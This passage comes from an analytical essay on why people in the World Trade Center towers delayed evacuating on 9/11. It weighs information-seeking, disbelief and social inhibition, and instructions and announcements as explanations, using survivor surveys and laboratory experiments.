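These people had a large effect on everyone else. On the 35th floor of the North Tower, a group was still discussing what had happened when one of the bosses ran through shouting for everybody to get out. He was usually calm, and one of the group took his alarm as proof that the situation was serious. A man on the 27th floor saw no pressing reason to leave, but did so because his superior told him to. About 30 per cent of the people who had needed telling then told friends or colleagues. By the time the stairs were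 filling up, just seeing everyone else leave was enough to persuade a survivor on the 80th floor of the South Tower to go.

The time a person spent milling depended heavily on who else was on the floor. A single warden who remembered the 1993 bombing could shorten it, and a boss who wanted to hear the official account could prolong it, as happened on the 25th floor.

The same interviews contain evidence that doesn't fit this view well. Some people in both towers decided early on that they were in danger, which is what checking was supposed to help them decide, but they still kept looking for information or waited until somebody told them to go, in some cases for as long as 15 minutes. A woman on the 28th floor of the North Tower knew that she ought to do something, but she did not want to go separately from her group and felt relieved when they all decided to leave. Her delay seems to have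 had more to do with social inhibition than with a need for information.

### Where this differs from denial

Only 18 of the 121 people in the South Tower sample went straight back to what they had been doing, which does not fit a simple theory of denial. If people had stayed because they refused to believe that anything was seriously wrong, most of them should have ignored the event. Irving Janis and Leon Mann's influential 1977 account of emergency decisions lists a lack of interest in the emergency among the forms of denial. Almost all of those who kept working had no immediate view of a window or of other people, so they may have had very little to deny.

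Denial also cannot explain why people who sensed danger immediately still looked around and asked questions, or why nearly a quarter of the South Tower sample left without ever feeling at risk. In Kuligowski's model, a person can leave on a trusted colleague's word without sharing the colleague's fear. Perceived risk can also fall. Some people in the South Tower thought at first that they were in an emergency, then changed their minds when they heard that it was in the North Tower. They were wrong, but they were responding to new information.

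Lindell and Perry's model also predicts that people search for information more when a situation is more ambiguous, as it was in the South Tower. People in Kuligowski's sample did check more often there, partly because some started milling again after each new piece of news. But NIST's survey found that more people looked for information in the North Tower than in the South. The findings may differ because the studies counted different things, but the evidence does not clearly support the model.

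Kuligowski's model allows for some disbelief through normalcy bias, the tendency to treat an unusual event as an ordinary one. A woman on the 61st floor of the South Tower heard a very loud bang and thought that a lift had crashed, because that had happened in her building some months earlier. This could be called denial or a fair guess based on the last such bang she had heard, and her account would probably be the same either way.

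### How far to trust the model

Kuligowski's model, which she calls predictive, has not yet predicted anything. She developed it from these 245 accounts and adjusted it until it fitted them, so the good fit is little evidence of how it would do in another fire. She asks other researchers to test it on other events. She also notes that her sample was not random, and that people interviewed up to four years later may have reinterpreted what they did in the light of the collapse. Reinterpretation matters most for the first threshold. Survivors who say they left because they realised they were in danger may be remembering that realisation or adding it afterwards.

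Kuligowski's study, like the other survivor studies, leaves out the dead, which makes checking look safer than it was. She sees no prior reason to think the dead were very different from the survivors, but allows that an unknown number may have spent too long milling. Her model describes what people did and in what order, but not how long it took.

In *Model Building* (2015), Kuligowski tried to fill that gap with a version that a computer could run. Each simulated person is in a "normal", "investigating" or "evacuating" state and moves between these states according to the risk they perceive. The model's main assumption is that perceived risk is the main factor in when people decide to leave.

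The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015), in *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, list several analyses of World Trade Center survivors that examined it:

- Kuligowski and Mileti, using NIST's telephone survey, found that perceived risk had no direct effect on delay in either tower.
- Sherman and colleagues, with 1,139 questionnaires, found that people who thought the situation less serious waited longer. The coefficient was −0.25, a modest relationship.
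- Gershon and colleagues found that for people who thought the situation was serious, the odds of a shorter delay were 3.78 times as high.
- Day and colleagues, using the HEED interviews, found that high perceived risk went with responding early, but that low perceived risk did not predict leaving late.

These studies differed in what they measured. NIST asked a yes-or-no question about whether people had believed that others were in danger of being killed. Sherman and colleagues asked how serious the situation had seemed, on a four-point scale. The people on the 77th floor of the South Tower who feared for those in the North Tower could easily have answered yes to NIST's question and still seen no reason to hurry, so the survey's null result may be due more to the question than to any lack of effect from risk. But that result comes from the best sample, and a model in which perceived risk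 drives the timing should account for it.

The two surveys agree more closely on information-seeking. Sherman and colleagues found that people who saw less risk looked for less information, and Kuligowski and Mileti found a weak link in the same direction in one tower. This fits the view that a sense of danger prompts people to check, and counts against the idea that they checked because they did not take the event seriously. It does not show how much they needed to know before they left.

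Evidence from other events is more useful, because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit it. Benigno Aguirre, Dennis Wenger and Gabriela Vigo tested emergent norm theory on the 1993 bombing and, as Kuligowski reports, found that people who perceived more risk started leaving sooner, while groups with stronger social ties took longer to start. The first finding supports her model. The second suggests that friends and close colleagues may have spent longer reaching an agreement or looking after one another, even if each learned something from the conversation.

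*Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* (2018) tests Lindell and Perry's model using telephone surveys of residents near petrochemical plants, with 400 people surveyed in each of 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012. What residents thought of the recommended action, and what they thought others expected, predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors in a chemical release, but how threatening they thought the danger was did not. The result may not carry over to a building that has just been hit, because the accident was hypothetical and the residents had lived near the plants for years. But it fits the people who left the towers because their boss told them to, without feeling any danger themselves.

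## The view that disbelief and other people's calm held them back

Kuligowski's model allows for some disbelief, but the journalist Amanda Ripley treats disbelief as the main explanation. Ripley interviewed survivors of the towers and of many other disasters, and concluded that much of the waiting was a natural mistake, made by people who could not accept what was happening and so behaved for a while as if it were not. Social psychologists add that an uncertain person sees colleagues who seem calm and takes this as proof that nothing is seriously wrong.

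### Disbelief

The main example in Ripley's *How to Get Out Alive* (2005) is Elia Zedeño, who worked for the Port Authority on the 73rd floor of the North Tower. During the 1993 bombing she had been stuck in a smoky lift for about an hour. When the plane hit, she felt the tower lurch as if it might topple, held on to her desk and lifted her feet off the floor. She shouted "What's happening?" and, Ripley reports, wanted somebody to shout back that everything was fine and it was all in her head. Instead, a co-worker screamed at her to get out. Zedeño reached for her purse, then walked in circles looking for other things to take, and picked up a book. She said it was like being in a trance. Years later she still wondered what she would have done if nobody had answered.

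Ripley (2024) argues in *The Unthinkable* that people caught in a disaster pass through disbelief, then deliberation, then action. Milling belongs to the second phase, so Ripley agrees with Kuligowski that people talk things over before they act but, unlike Kuligowski, thinks they first lose time to denial. "It's not that they're idiots," Ripley told WHYY's *What we learned about disaster response from 9/11*, calling the delay a normal human reaction.

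Normalcy bias is easy to find in the survivors' accounts. HSToday's *September 11* describes a man in the South Tower who remembered a memo about repairs to air-handling equipment some floors above him and assumed that the repairs had caused an explosion. Another South Tower survivor, on a floor in the 100s, heard from a co-worker that there was a fire in the other building and packed a gym bag, expecting to come back after a workout. In the North Tower, someone on a floor in the 70s decided to walk to the bottom and go back up if everything looked all right.

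It is harder to show that these people were biased. Michael Lindell, whose decision model underlies much of Kuligowski's work, told Ripley that most people never experience a disaster, so the most reasonable first reaction is "This can't possibly be happening to me". At the Trade Center the ordinary explanation had usually been right. Fire engines from across the street were sometimes called there eight times a day, and Zedeño would hear days later that there had been smoke somewhere. A low first estimate of the danger is sensible, but keeping to it after the evidence has changed is an error. The man with the memo made a reasonable guess for the first minute. The person with the gym bag and the one who planned to come back up were both wrong about the danger, but both left.

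Ripley also argues that some people freeze. In 1977 a KLM jet hit a Pan Am 747 on the ground at Tenerife. The Pan Am passengers had at least a minute to get out before fire engulfed the plane, but 326 of the 396 people on board died. One survivor, whose husband had ordered her to move, looked back and saw her friend still seated with her hands folded. The psychologist Daniel Johnson saw a similar response in a laboratory when he put people under pressure to do simple but unfamiliar tasks. About 45 per cent stopped moving or speaking for 30 seconds or more.

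A half-minute delay can be fatal in a burning plane, but it accounts for little of the three to five minutes that a typical survivor waited in the towers. In the North Tower, 91 per cent of the survivors in NIST's survey had started to leave before the second plane hit, which does not fit Ripley's statement to Big Think that people most often shut down and do nothing when the moment to act arrives. The survey could not include anyone who froze and never left, but there would have to be a great many such people to change this conclusion.

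Zedeño's story is more of a problem for the view that people were checking. She knew the crash was serious, since she expected the ceiling to fall and the building to cave in. Her shout was a request for information, and she got a clear answer almost immediately. If she had been waiting only for information, we would expect her to have left then. Not everybody on the lower floors delayed. Manuel Chea, whose house had burned down the year before, ran for the nearest stairs on the 49th floor as soon as the building stopped swaying, and noticed colleagues collecting their things as he went.

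### The smoke-filled room

The classic evidence on other people's calm is an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent in the wall, and the experimenters watched whether anyone left to report it. The experimenters ended each session after six minutes, by which time it was hard to see across the room.

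Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75 per cent) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters and who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. When all three people in the room were genuine participants, somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups (38 per cent).

That last figure is worse than it looks, because any of the three people in a group could have reported the smoke, and none of them had been told to act calm. If each person had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25).

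The students who stayed had noticed the smoke. When the experimenters asked about it afterwards, they gave harmless explanations, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

Latané and Darley proposed that people who are unsure whether something is an emergency try not to look alarmed while they check whether anyone else is. If everyone does this at once, each person sees a calm room and reasonably concludes, from misleading evidence, that there is no emergency.

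How much other people's calm should reassure someone depends on how often frightened people hide their fear. The median North Tower survivor was with seven people. Suppose, for illustration, that half of frightened people show their fear. Seven calm companions would then be strong evidence of safety, because all seven would look calm in less than 1 per cent of real emergencies. If only one frightened person in ten shows it, all seven would look calm in nearly half of real emergencies, and their calm would be almost no evidence of safety. This calculation assumes that people hide their fear independently. If they copy one another's composure, their calm is even weaker evidence.

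Some of this research does not apply to an evacuation. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives two reasons why people in groups do less. One is diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes that somebody else will deal with the problem. A student might not report smoke for this reason, but office workers have to walk down the stairs themselves. The other is social inhibition, which could affect both the student and the office workers.

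It is also unclear how far the effect extends outside the laboratory. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video footage of real public conflicts in several countries, in which bystanders usually intervened, and help was more likely when more people were there. But people can recognise a fight without asking anyone else. Latané and Darley's result is about events that might be harmless, which is more like the situation of someone at an inside desk in the South Tower.

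### A fire alarm and one calm neighbour

Nearly fifty years later, Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested whether the idea applied to leaving a room. They recruited 150 people and told them the study was about attention and head movements. Each person stood at a screen matching pictures, and after ten minutes a fire alarm went off with a siren and flashing lights.

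A third of the participants were alone. Another third had somebody beside them who looked up at the alarm, carried on with the task, and shrugged if asked what to do. The rest had somebody beside them who looked up, turned and walked out. Half of each third took part in the real laboratory, and half in a virtual copy of it, wearing a headset. The table shows how many of the 25 people in each of the six resulting groups walked to the exit.

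| Who was with the participant | Real room | Virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 17 | 9 |
| Someone who ignored the alarm | 3 | 6 |
| Someone who left | 23 | 15 |

In the real room, one calm neighbour cut the number who left from 17 to 3. This strongly confirms the 1968 result, using a different danger signal and one stooge instead of two. The experiment also adds a finding that matters for the towers, that a neighbour who left made others more likely to go. The effects were in the same direction in the virtual room, but the calm neighbour made much less difference there, perhaps because 68 per cent of those participants thought the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with 20 per cent in the real room.

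The study did not repeat the condition with three genuine participants, so it shows that people follow a calm neighbour but not that a group of worried people will calm one another by accident. It also gives little evidence about how long a calm neighbour might delay people, because the session ended when they reached the door or finished their block of pictures, and among those who left, the neighbour's behaviour made no reliable difference to how soon they moved.

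It is less clear why the neighbour had so much influence. If people took the neighbour's calm as evidence of safety, they should have felt less at risk. Their risk ratings varied with the neighbour's behaviour, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.08), and the ratings did not help to predict who left. People may have felt the same unease in all three conditions but found it harder to act on with somebody standing there. In an earlier review, Kinateder and colleagues had suggested that passive companions might make people feel safer or might lead them to set aside their own judgement. They also cited cinema experiments in which audience members who stayed put could stop others from leaving.

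An experiment with a bus in a road tunnel resembles the smoke-filled room experiment. In *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, passengers saw smoke surround the bus and only talked about it, although some became nervous. A siren alarmed all of them, but they stayed in their seats. The first nine got up, in groups of four and five, 14 seconds after the siren started, when a recorded voice was telling them to go to the nearest exit. The next few got up 23 seconds later. Social inhibition could explain the delay, or the passengers could have been waiting for instructions, especially since they knew they had signed up for an evacuation experiment.

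### Calm and routine in the towers

The best evidence for this view from the towers is the Columbia survey. Gershon and colleagues found that 15 per cent of respondents at first thought the situation was minor and did not consider leaving, while 49 per cent thought it serious enough to leave immediately. About a third fell in between. Only 18 per cent thought their building might collapse. People who saw the event as serious from the start tended to leave sooner, which is consistent with this view.

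Ninety-six per cent of respondents said they had acted calmly. Among the most common reasons were that others had stayed calm, that they were giving others emotional support, and that they were afraid others would panic if they did. The researchers describe people as eager to keep up a "façade of calmness" even when they did not feel calm, which is very close to Latané and Darley's explanation of the smoke-filled room. However, the survey asked about behaviour during the whole evacuation, including the long walk downstairs, where staying composed probably helped everyone. The answers therefore don't show how many people had hidden their fear at their desks a few minutes earlier. Some respondents also said they were calm because they did not feel that their lives were in danger.

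The claim that people carried on with their routines has much less support. WYSO's web page for Ripley's radio appearance, *Identifying Who Survives Disasters* (2008), describes workers who "dithered at their desks", telephoning relatives and turning off computers. Ripley puts the number who turned off their computers at about 1,000, or about one in fifteen of those who got out. In NIST's samples, 3 per cent of North Tower survivors (around 13 people) and 6 per cent of South Tower survivors (around 22) said they had kept working.

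One of them was the survivor who went back to the fax machine. This person told Averill and colleagues that they went back because they "felt safe", having watched documentaries and been informed that the building was safe. This misplaced confidence persisted during the attack, but it came from what the survivor had learned about the building beforehand, not from coworkers' calm.

The theory also includes fear of embarrassment, and the Columbia questionnaire asked about similar worries. Five per cent of respondents were reluctant to leave because they did not want to waste time on a false alarm. Two per cent worried that their supervisor would disapprove, and another 2 per cent that leaving might harm their employment. Sixteen per cent gave some other reason. People may not notice or admit that they held back because nobody else was moving, so these figures probably understate the effect.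 Respondents who reported hesitating for one or more reasons had 3.71 times the odds of a late start, but this adds little evidence because hesitating and starting late are nearly the same thing.

### Telling inhibition apart from checking

Calm colleagues appear to have held people back less in the towers than calm strangers did in the laboratory, where nine in ten students did nothing about the smoke for six minutes. On the lower and middle floors of the North Tower, where most people had company, three-quarters of survivors had left within five minutes. The obvious explanation is that a lurching building is a much stronger sign of danger than smoke from a vent, and that people holding on to a desk cannot easily look calm. This fits the theory, but it means that inhibition mattered less in the North Tower.

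Any effect of disbelief and other people's calm should be easier to see in the South Tower, where people had weaker signs of danger to themselves and more time to look at one another. People there did wait somewhat longer on the middle floors. But the view that people delayed to check what was happening also predicts this, because ambiguous signs give them more to find out.

Reasons for leaving are similarly hard to interpret. When NIST asked for the single main reason, 14 per cent of North Tower survivors said that somebody had told them to go and 9 per cent that friends or co-workers were leaving. In the South Tower the figures were 21 and 11 per cent. Other people's departure prompted many to leave, much as it did in Kinateder and Warren's laboratory, but a shout of "get out" provides both information and permission to go. One South Tower survivor, on a floor in the 90s, heard a noise,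 looked out of the window, then noticed people picking up their bags and followed them. "I didn't have to investigate," the survivor said. The others may have served as a reliable source of information, as the checking view suggests, or made it acceptable to leave, as the inhibition view suggests. Only about a quarter of survivors in each tower thought they had left before the people around them, which is also consistent with both views.

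Inhibition is clearest when a person already believes there is danger, is not seeking more information, and stays because the others are staying. Kuligowski's interviews include at least one such case, the woman on the 28th floor who did not want to leave without her group. Inhibition may also partly explain why close-knit groups were slow to leave in the 1993 bombing, since Gershon and colleagues report that these groups were slow even when individuals in them saw more danger.

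The clearest sign that someone was checking is that they stayed because of a specific doubt and left when somebody settled it. The man on the 78th floor of the North Tower who rang the police to ask whether to evacuate is a good example, as are the people who decided it was not an earthquake because New Jersey was not shaking.

A direct test would compare people who were alone with people in company. If other people's calm delayed evacuation, those who were alone should have left sooner, as lone participants did in the smoke-filled room experiment. But only about 40 of NIST's 440 North Tower respondents were alone, too few to detect any but a large difference, and they also had nobody to shout at them to get out.

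Many cases do not fit neatly into either explanation. On a floor in the 50s of the South Tower, one survivor looked up at the North Tower and saw a gaping hole and smoke, and a Bloomberg headline reported that a plane had hit it. The group knew what had happened, but they still "stood kind of paralyzed", unsure whether to close the desk and leave or whether the working day was over. Neither disbelief nor a shortage of news explains this very well. The survivor said they were "looking for guidance", and they might have left quickly if anyone in charge had told them to.

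## The view that instructions and procedures caused the waiting

On a third view, many people waited because they had learned to, or because someone told them to that morning. The Port Authority had taught people in the towers that somebody would tell them what to do in an emergency, so the South Tower survivor who was "looking for guidance" had good reason to expect some. Gershon and colleagues come close to this view. They found that most people knew little about the building or its emergency plan, and took this to mean that employers and managers had not prepared them. They thought better training was probably the easiest way to reduce even the delays that look like personal choices, such as stopping to pack a bag.

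### A plan for a small fire

Phased evacuation is a standard way to deal with a fire in a tall building. According to *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, fire chiefs said that emptying a skyscraper creates many new problems, especially for people who are disabled or in poor health. If the fire is on one floor, it is safer to move a few hundred people than several thousand.

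Under the Port Authority's scripts, a deputy fire safety director at a command desk in each tower's lobby would announce that there was smoke near certain floors and ask people to wait until they heard their own floor number. A second script told people on that floor to take the nearest stairs. The fire safety director could change the wording to suit the emergency. The 2001 procedures manual covered subjects from bomb threats to political demonstrations, but did not specifically cover an aircraft hitting the building.

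The plan relied on employees on each floor. Searchers gathered their colleagues, a deputy warden moved them into the corridor, and the floor warden rang the lobby, described the problem and passed on the reply. The warden and the fire safety director then chose a stairwell together. This procedure works if the person in the lobby knows more than the people upstairs. On 11 September, a fire chief in the North Tower lobby thought that television viewers knew more than he did about what was happening a hundred floors above him.

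### What people practised

The Port Authority held fire drills every six months and gave tenants three days' notice. After the alarm sounded, wardens gathered people in the central hallway, near a stairwell, and pointed out the nearest stairs. They told people not to use the lifts, to obey the deputy fire safety director and, if told to move, to go down three floors. A 1973 New York City law barred employers and building managers from making anyone enter a stairwell during a drill. Averill and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been fear of lawsuits and the cost of lost working time.

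Two-thirds of NIST's respondents had taken part in a drill in the previous year. Of those shown a stairwell by a warden, 82 per cent had not gone into it. In the Columbia sample, 80 per cent had been in a drill at some time, but only 10 per cent had ever entered a stairwell during one, and 6 per cent had left the building.

People had therefore practised standing in a hallway and listening. The 9/11 Commission found that most remembered being taught simply to await instructions. Half of the Columbia respondents said they had not felt confident leaving the building without directions from fire or security staff, and only a fifth had known what to do if the alarm sounded.

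Some people waited for instructions, as they had practised. On a floor in the 30s of the North Tower, a group went out to the hallway to listen because they expected a person or a loudspeaker to tell them what to do. On a floor in the 60s, a survivor heard a secretary ask, "Aren't we supposed to wait for an announcement?" Among the people NIST interviewed face to face, 14 of 124 in the North Tower and 12 of 69 in the South Tower had waited for instructions.

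The training affected wardens differently. A fire warden from a floor in the 50s of the South Tower had gone down several floors when the warden thought, "Why am I running?", remembered the job and took a lift back up. The warden checked for colleagues, rang security as the training required, and was still answering the telephone when the second plane hit. Duties like these probably explain why members of fire safety teams started to leave later than others in the Columbia survey.

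### The order to leave the North Tower

The deputy fire safety director in the North Tower lobby first helped a woman injured by flying glass, then began writing down calls from wardens. He told the affected floors that staff were investigating an alarm and added, "Please stand by." In the Commission's slightly different account, he told people on floors where alarms had gone off to move at least two floors below the smoke and wait there. Either way, he was following the plan for a small fire. He did not know for about ten minutes that an airliner had hit the building.

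By then the deputy had concluded that many floors were involved, and he ordered everybody out. At first he read from the script, but later he told people to take the stairs and stay out of the lifts, which he said were crashing. Fire chiefs arriving in the lobby heard from another official that the order had gone out within one minute of the crash, which doesn't match the deputy's recollection.

Few people heard the announcement in any case. A fireball had wrecked the announcement equipment on the 22nd floor, but the deputy did not know this. At 9:20 someone on the 39th floor called the Port Authority police to complain, "We're not getting any messages." But in NIST's survey, 14 per cent of North Tower survivors reported getting information from an announcement, so some of the loudspeakers may have worked.

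The broken loudspeakers probably made less difference than one might expect. If the evacuation order went out at about 8:56, three-quarters of the survivors from the lower and middle floors had already left their floors by then. The fault also blocked the earlier message to stand by. If the system had worked, many people would first have heard an instruction to wait, and some of them might have left later than they did.

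### The announcements in the South Tower

The loudspeakers in the South Tower worked. At 8:49 the deputy fire safety director on duty there told his counterpart in the North Tower that he would not order people out until he heard from "the boss from the Fire Department or somebody". An announcement then said that there was a fire in the North Tower, that the South Tower was secure, and that people should return to their offices.

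NIST pieced this wording together from survivors' accounts, and people remembered it differently. In American RadioWorks' *The Response on the Ground*, Brian Clark, who worked on the 84th floor, recalled a voice saying there was "no need to evacuate Building 2" and that people on their way out "may" use the lifts to go back. Some survivors took the announcement as a suggestion and others as an order. Nobody NIST interviewed remembered it as advice to leave.

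A second announcement followed at about 9:02, less than a minute before the plane hit. It repeated that the problem was in the other building, but told people that if conditions on their floor warranted it, "you may wish to start an orderly evacuation". The exact wording is known because someone on a floor in the 90s was leaving a message on a home answering machine at the time. Averill and colleagues found only one mention of the announcement among the 745 accounts that Fahy and Proulx (2005) collected from newspapers, broadcasts and websites for *Analysis of Published Accounts of the World Trade Center Evacuation*, and could not explain why so few people recalled it.

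Investigators disagree about when the first announcement came. Averill and colleagues put it at 9:00, and the Commission at about 8:49. At 8:49 fewer than half of the South Tower's survivors had left their floors, so an announcement then could have kept many people at their desks. By 9:00 most had left their floors, so it could mainly have stopped people already on the way down. Several accounts fit the later time, including one from a survivor who started on a floor in the 70s and heard the announcement at about the 20th floor. Staff may also have made the announcement more than once.

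### Who turned back

In NIST's survey, 54 per cent of South Tower survivors got information from the loudspeakers. In the Columbia survey, 64 per cent knew of the announcement, and 86 per cent of those (55 per cent of the whole sample) had heard it themselves. Most of the others had probably left the building already or were in a lift.

One survivor from a floor in the 30s joined a group going to the stairs because a company manager had told staff to leave without waiting for the building's managers. The survivor then heard the announcement, remembered as "You may return to your office", and treated this permission as an order. The survivor left the stairwell, took a lift back up "as instructed", and was on the telephone telling a spouse that everything was fine when the second plane hit at about 9:03.

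Another survivor stepped out at the 9th floor to take a lift back up, got talking, did not notice that the lift was going down, and then left the building. Some people who had not yet set off took the announcement as confirmation that they should stay. On a floor in the 70s, one survivor and a boss went from desk to desk answering telephones to reassure callers that everyone was all right.

Many people kept going despite the announcement. One, who was ill and had a painful leg, was angry to hear it because they had felt in danger and had learned in 1993 not to trust such messages. A fire warden on a floor in the 60s told people to ignore it. A survivor who heard it at about the 78th floor kept going down, partly to avoid holding up the people behind. Another, who heard it near the 20th floor, shouted at others to keep moving and admitted having "intentionally lied to people", because they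 would be safer outside and anyone turning round would have blocked the stairs.

These people weighed the announcement against what they had seen and what others were doing, much as Kuligowski's model would predict. An instruction from someone far away was one more piece of information, and a nearby warden could have more influence.

Security officials who were not fire safety staff gave the same advice in person, which was harder to ignore. In the ground-floor lobby, they told a group of about 20 people who had come down by lift to go back up. Others did the same in the upper sky lobby, where crowds were waiting for the express lifts.

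### Why staff kept people inside

The deputy and the director of fire safety for the whole complex both died when the South Tower collapsed, so investigators could not interview them. Telling people that the fire was in the other building was consistent with the written procedures, but the Commission found no procedure for telling them to stay or go back, and nobody is known to have instructed the deputy to do so.

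There were plausible reasons for the advice to stay inside. Debris and people were falling onto the plaza. Building staff also had to consider how thousands more people would affect those leaving the North Tower and the firefighters going in. American RadioWorks notes that many people had been injured during the 1993 evacuation. Above all, nobody giving advice seems to have imagined a second plane. One of the first fire chiefs to arrive called the idea "beyond our consciousness".

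The Commission thought the advice to stay was understandable in that context. It was more critical of sending people back from the lobby, since staff could have kept them there or sent them out through the underground concourse.

By 8:57 fire chiefs had asked building staff and a Port Authority police officer to evacuate the South Tower, because they thought the damage to the North Tower made the whole complex unsafe. In *First Chief on the Scene*, published in Fire Engineering, a battalion chief recalls telling the fire safety director to evacuate the South Tower. At 9:00 the Port Authority's police commander ordered everyone out of the complex, but over a radio channel that the deputy in the South Tower could not hear. Nobody knows whether the chiefs' request reached the deputy, though it may be why the 9:02 announcement was different.

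The deputy had said he would wait for the Fire Department, and people on the floors above were waiting for him. Some employers did not wait, including Morgan Stanley, which had more than 20 floors in the South Tower and evacuated its staff on the decision of its own security officials.

### What callers heard from the police and 911

People who distrusted the loudspeakers or could not hear them often used the telephone. The Port Authority police generally gave the best advice. At 8:49 someone from Morgan Stanley's securities department asked whether there had been an order to evacuate the South Tower. The officer replied, "We are trying to do that right now", and said that everybody should get out. At 8:53 an officer told a caller on the 95th floor of the South Tower to bring everyone down. But officers at the same desk told other callers to stand by.

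Most 911 operators told callers to stay where they were, following the standard advice for a fire in a tall building, which was to stay low and wait for firefighters. The operators did not know which floors the planes had hit, so they could not tell callers whether they were above or below the fire. They were never told of the chiefs' decision to empty both towers, and many continued to give the standard advice for the next hour. One operator told a caller on the 73rd floor of the South Tower to stay put, although the caller protested that oxygen was running out. Some operators broke with the procedure and told callers to leave if they could.

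The most damaging example involved a group of Port Authority employees on the 64th floor of the North Tower, who were not trapped but had not left straight after the crash. At 8:59 the police desk at Newark Airport told somebody in touch with them that they should evacuate. At 9:10 the Jersey City desk told the group to stay near the stairwells and wait for the police. At 9:31 the Newark desk said they should "absolutely" leave. They eventually started down, but most died when the tower collapsed.

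The group on the 64th floor asked for confirmation repeatedly and got contradictory answers. Their case fits the checking view and the instructions view equally well. They asked because they were unsure, and they seem to have stayed so long because of the answers they got. Their case was unusual because most people on the upper floors left without asking anyone in authority.

### How much of the delay this explains

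Relatively few people waited for someone in charge. No more than 15 per cent of respondents in any of the survivor studies said they had waited for directions or information, and only 1 per cent in the Columbia survey had tried to get permission to leave. These figures do not count people who had learned to expect an announcement and so felt less urgency without consciously waiting for one. Even so, waiting for instructions seems unlikely to account for more than a minority of the delay.

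The two towers also had similar delays, averaging about six minutes, although only the South Tower had working loudspeakers. If the announcements had been the main cause, its occupants should have delayed much longer. They did delay a little longer on the middle floors, but the weaker signs of danger there could explain that.

Gershon and colleagues offer more direct evidence. In the South Tower, people who heard an announcement had 1.51 times the odds of starting late (95 per cent confidence interval 1.07 to 2.14). This ratio measures the odds of a late start, not the length of the delay. For example, if 40 in every 100 people who did not hear an announcement started late, about 50 in every 100 who did hear one would have started late.

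The researchers think the announcement caused this by making it seem safe to go back to work. But waiting longer could also have made people more likely to hear the announcement. Anyone in the street by 9:00 could not have heard it, and anyone still at a desk had already waited more than thirteen minutes, over twice the average. Hearing the announcement would therefore be linked to longer waits even if it had not changed anyone's mind. If it was made at 8:49, as the Commission says, it could account for much more of the link.

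The usual figures also understate the effect of the announcements. NIST measured delay only until people left their own floor, so a survivor who set off, turned back and was at a desk again at 9:03 counts as having started to leave before the second crash. Of the people in the South Tower who gave reasons for leaving the stairs, 32 per cent cited the announcement, although some had only stepped out to hear it better. The surveys could not include anyone who went back to a high floor and died there.

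The drills also seem unlikely to have taught people to delay. If they had, people whose employers took emergency planning most seriously should have waited longest, but Gershon and colleagues found the opposite. They scored each respondent's workplace on measures such as a written plan, a person responsible for getting everyone out, a meeting place outside and a head count. The odds of starting early were 3.25 times as high for people with high scores as for people with extremely low ones in the North Tower, and 2.36 times as high in the South. The estimates are imprecise (the North Tower interval runs from 1.08 to 9.75), but both are in the same direction. How much people knew about the building and its exits had no detectable relationship with how soon they left.

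One explanation is that a head count and a meeting place prepare people to leave the building, whereas the Port Authority's drills prepared them to stand in a hallway. Well-organised employers may also have had managers who were quicker to tell people to go. Of the 208 people NIST interviewed face to face, 86 mentioned being told to evacuate, and most of them started to leave when they heard it. On the 40th floor of the North Tower, a fire warden ended one survivor's delay by grabbing the person's arm in the middle of an email. People in authority could shorten the wait as well as prolong it, so it is misleading to treat instructions only as a cause of delay.

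Instructions seem to explain some of the longest delays and some decisions to turn back much better than they explain the few minutes a typical survivor spent before leaving. NIST interviewed eight people who were still in their offices in the South Tower when the second plane hit. Five of them were managers or fire wardens. The other three had each decided more than once to leave, but announcements, ringing telephones and the wish to collect their things delayed them.

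### Whether a fuller message would have helped

Nearly all the South Tower survivors who looked for information wanted to know what had happened. The first announcement mentioned a fire in the other tower but, as survivors remember it, not a plane. People who could see the hole in the North Tower could tell that this was incomplete, but those without that view still had to ask what had happened.

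The experiment by Wood, Mileti and colleagues, published in print in 2018, suggests that better messages can shorten milling. People who read an emergency message with more about the danger and what to do were less inclined to look for further information before acting. The emergency was imaginary, so the experiment measured what people expected to do. The result may not hold in an office where colleagues are shouting and what people see through the windows differs from what they hear over the loudspeaker.

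A fuller announcement at 9:00 might have said that a large plane had hit the North Tower, that debris was falling on the plaza, and that people should walk down and leave through the concourse. That would have answered most of the questions people were asking. But the staff making the announcements did not know all this, and they did not think people needed to leave. With those beliefs, they could have given detailed reasons for staying, which might have persuaded more people to go back upstairs.

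## Whether looking for information made people leave later

Using better messages to shorten milling makes sense only if milling delays people. Survivors in the towers who looked for information left later than those who did not, by an average of between two and four minutes. That is a large difference, given that half of the North Tower's survivors had left their floors within about three minutes. It is less clear whether looking for information caused the delay, because people who stayed longer for other reasons also had more time to look.

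### NIST's path model

Path analysis is a set of ordinary regressions arranged in the order in which the researchers think things happened. Each regression predicts one step from all the earlier ones, so an early step can affect the outcome directly or through the steps in between. Averill and colleagues began with 14 kinds of factor, from demographic characteristics to injuries, and dropped those that did not help to predict delay in a preliminary look at the telephone survey. They kept six:

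- Environmental cues, scored from 0 to 2 according to whether the person had noticed severe and less severe signs of danger before leaving.
- Floor, meaning the number of floors between the person and the exit level.
- Information received, meaning whether anyone had told the person more about the event unasked.
- Perceived risk, meaning whether the person had believed that other people were in danger of being killed.
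- Information sought, meaning whether the person had tried to find out more, successfully or not.
- Pre-evacuation actions, a count of up to nine: talking to someone face to face, gathering belongings, telephoning, continuing to work, saving computer files, searching for others, fighting fire or smoke, moving to another floor and helping others.

The model has four equations. The first predicts perceived risk from cues, floor and information received. The next predicts information sought from those three and perceived risk, and another predicts actions from all of these. The last equation predicts delay from all six factors. In the North Tower it came out as:

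delay = 0.29 × cues − 0.17 × floor + 0.20 × information received − 0.02 × perceived risk + 0.10 × information sought + 0.47 × actions + error

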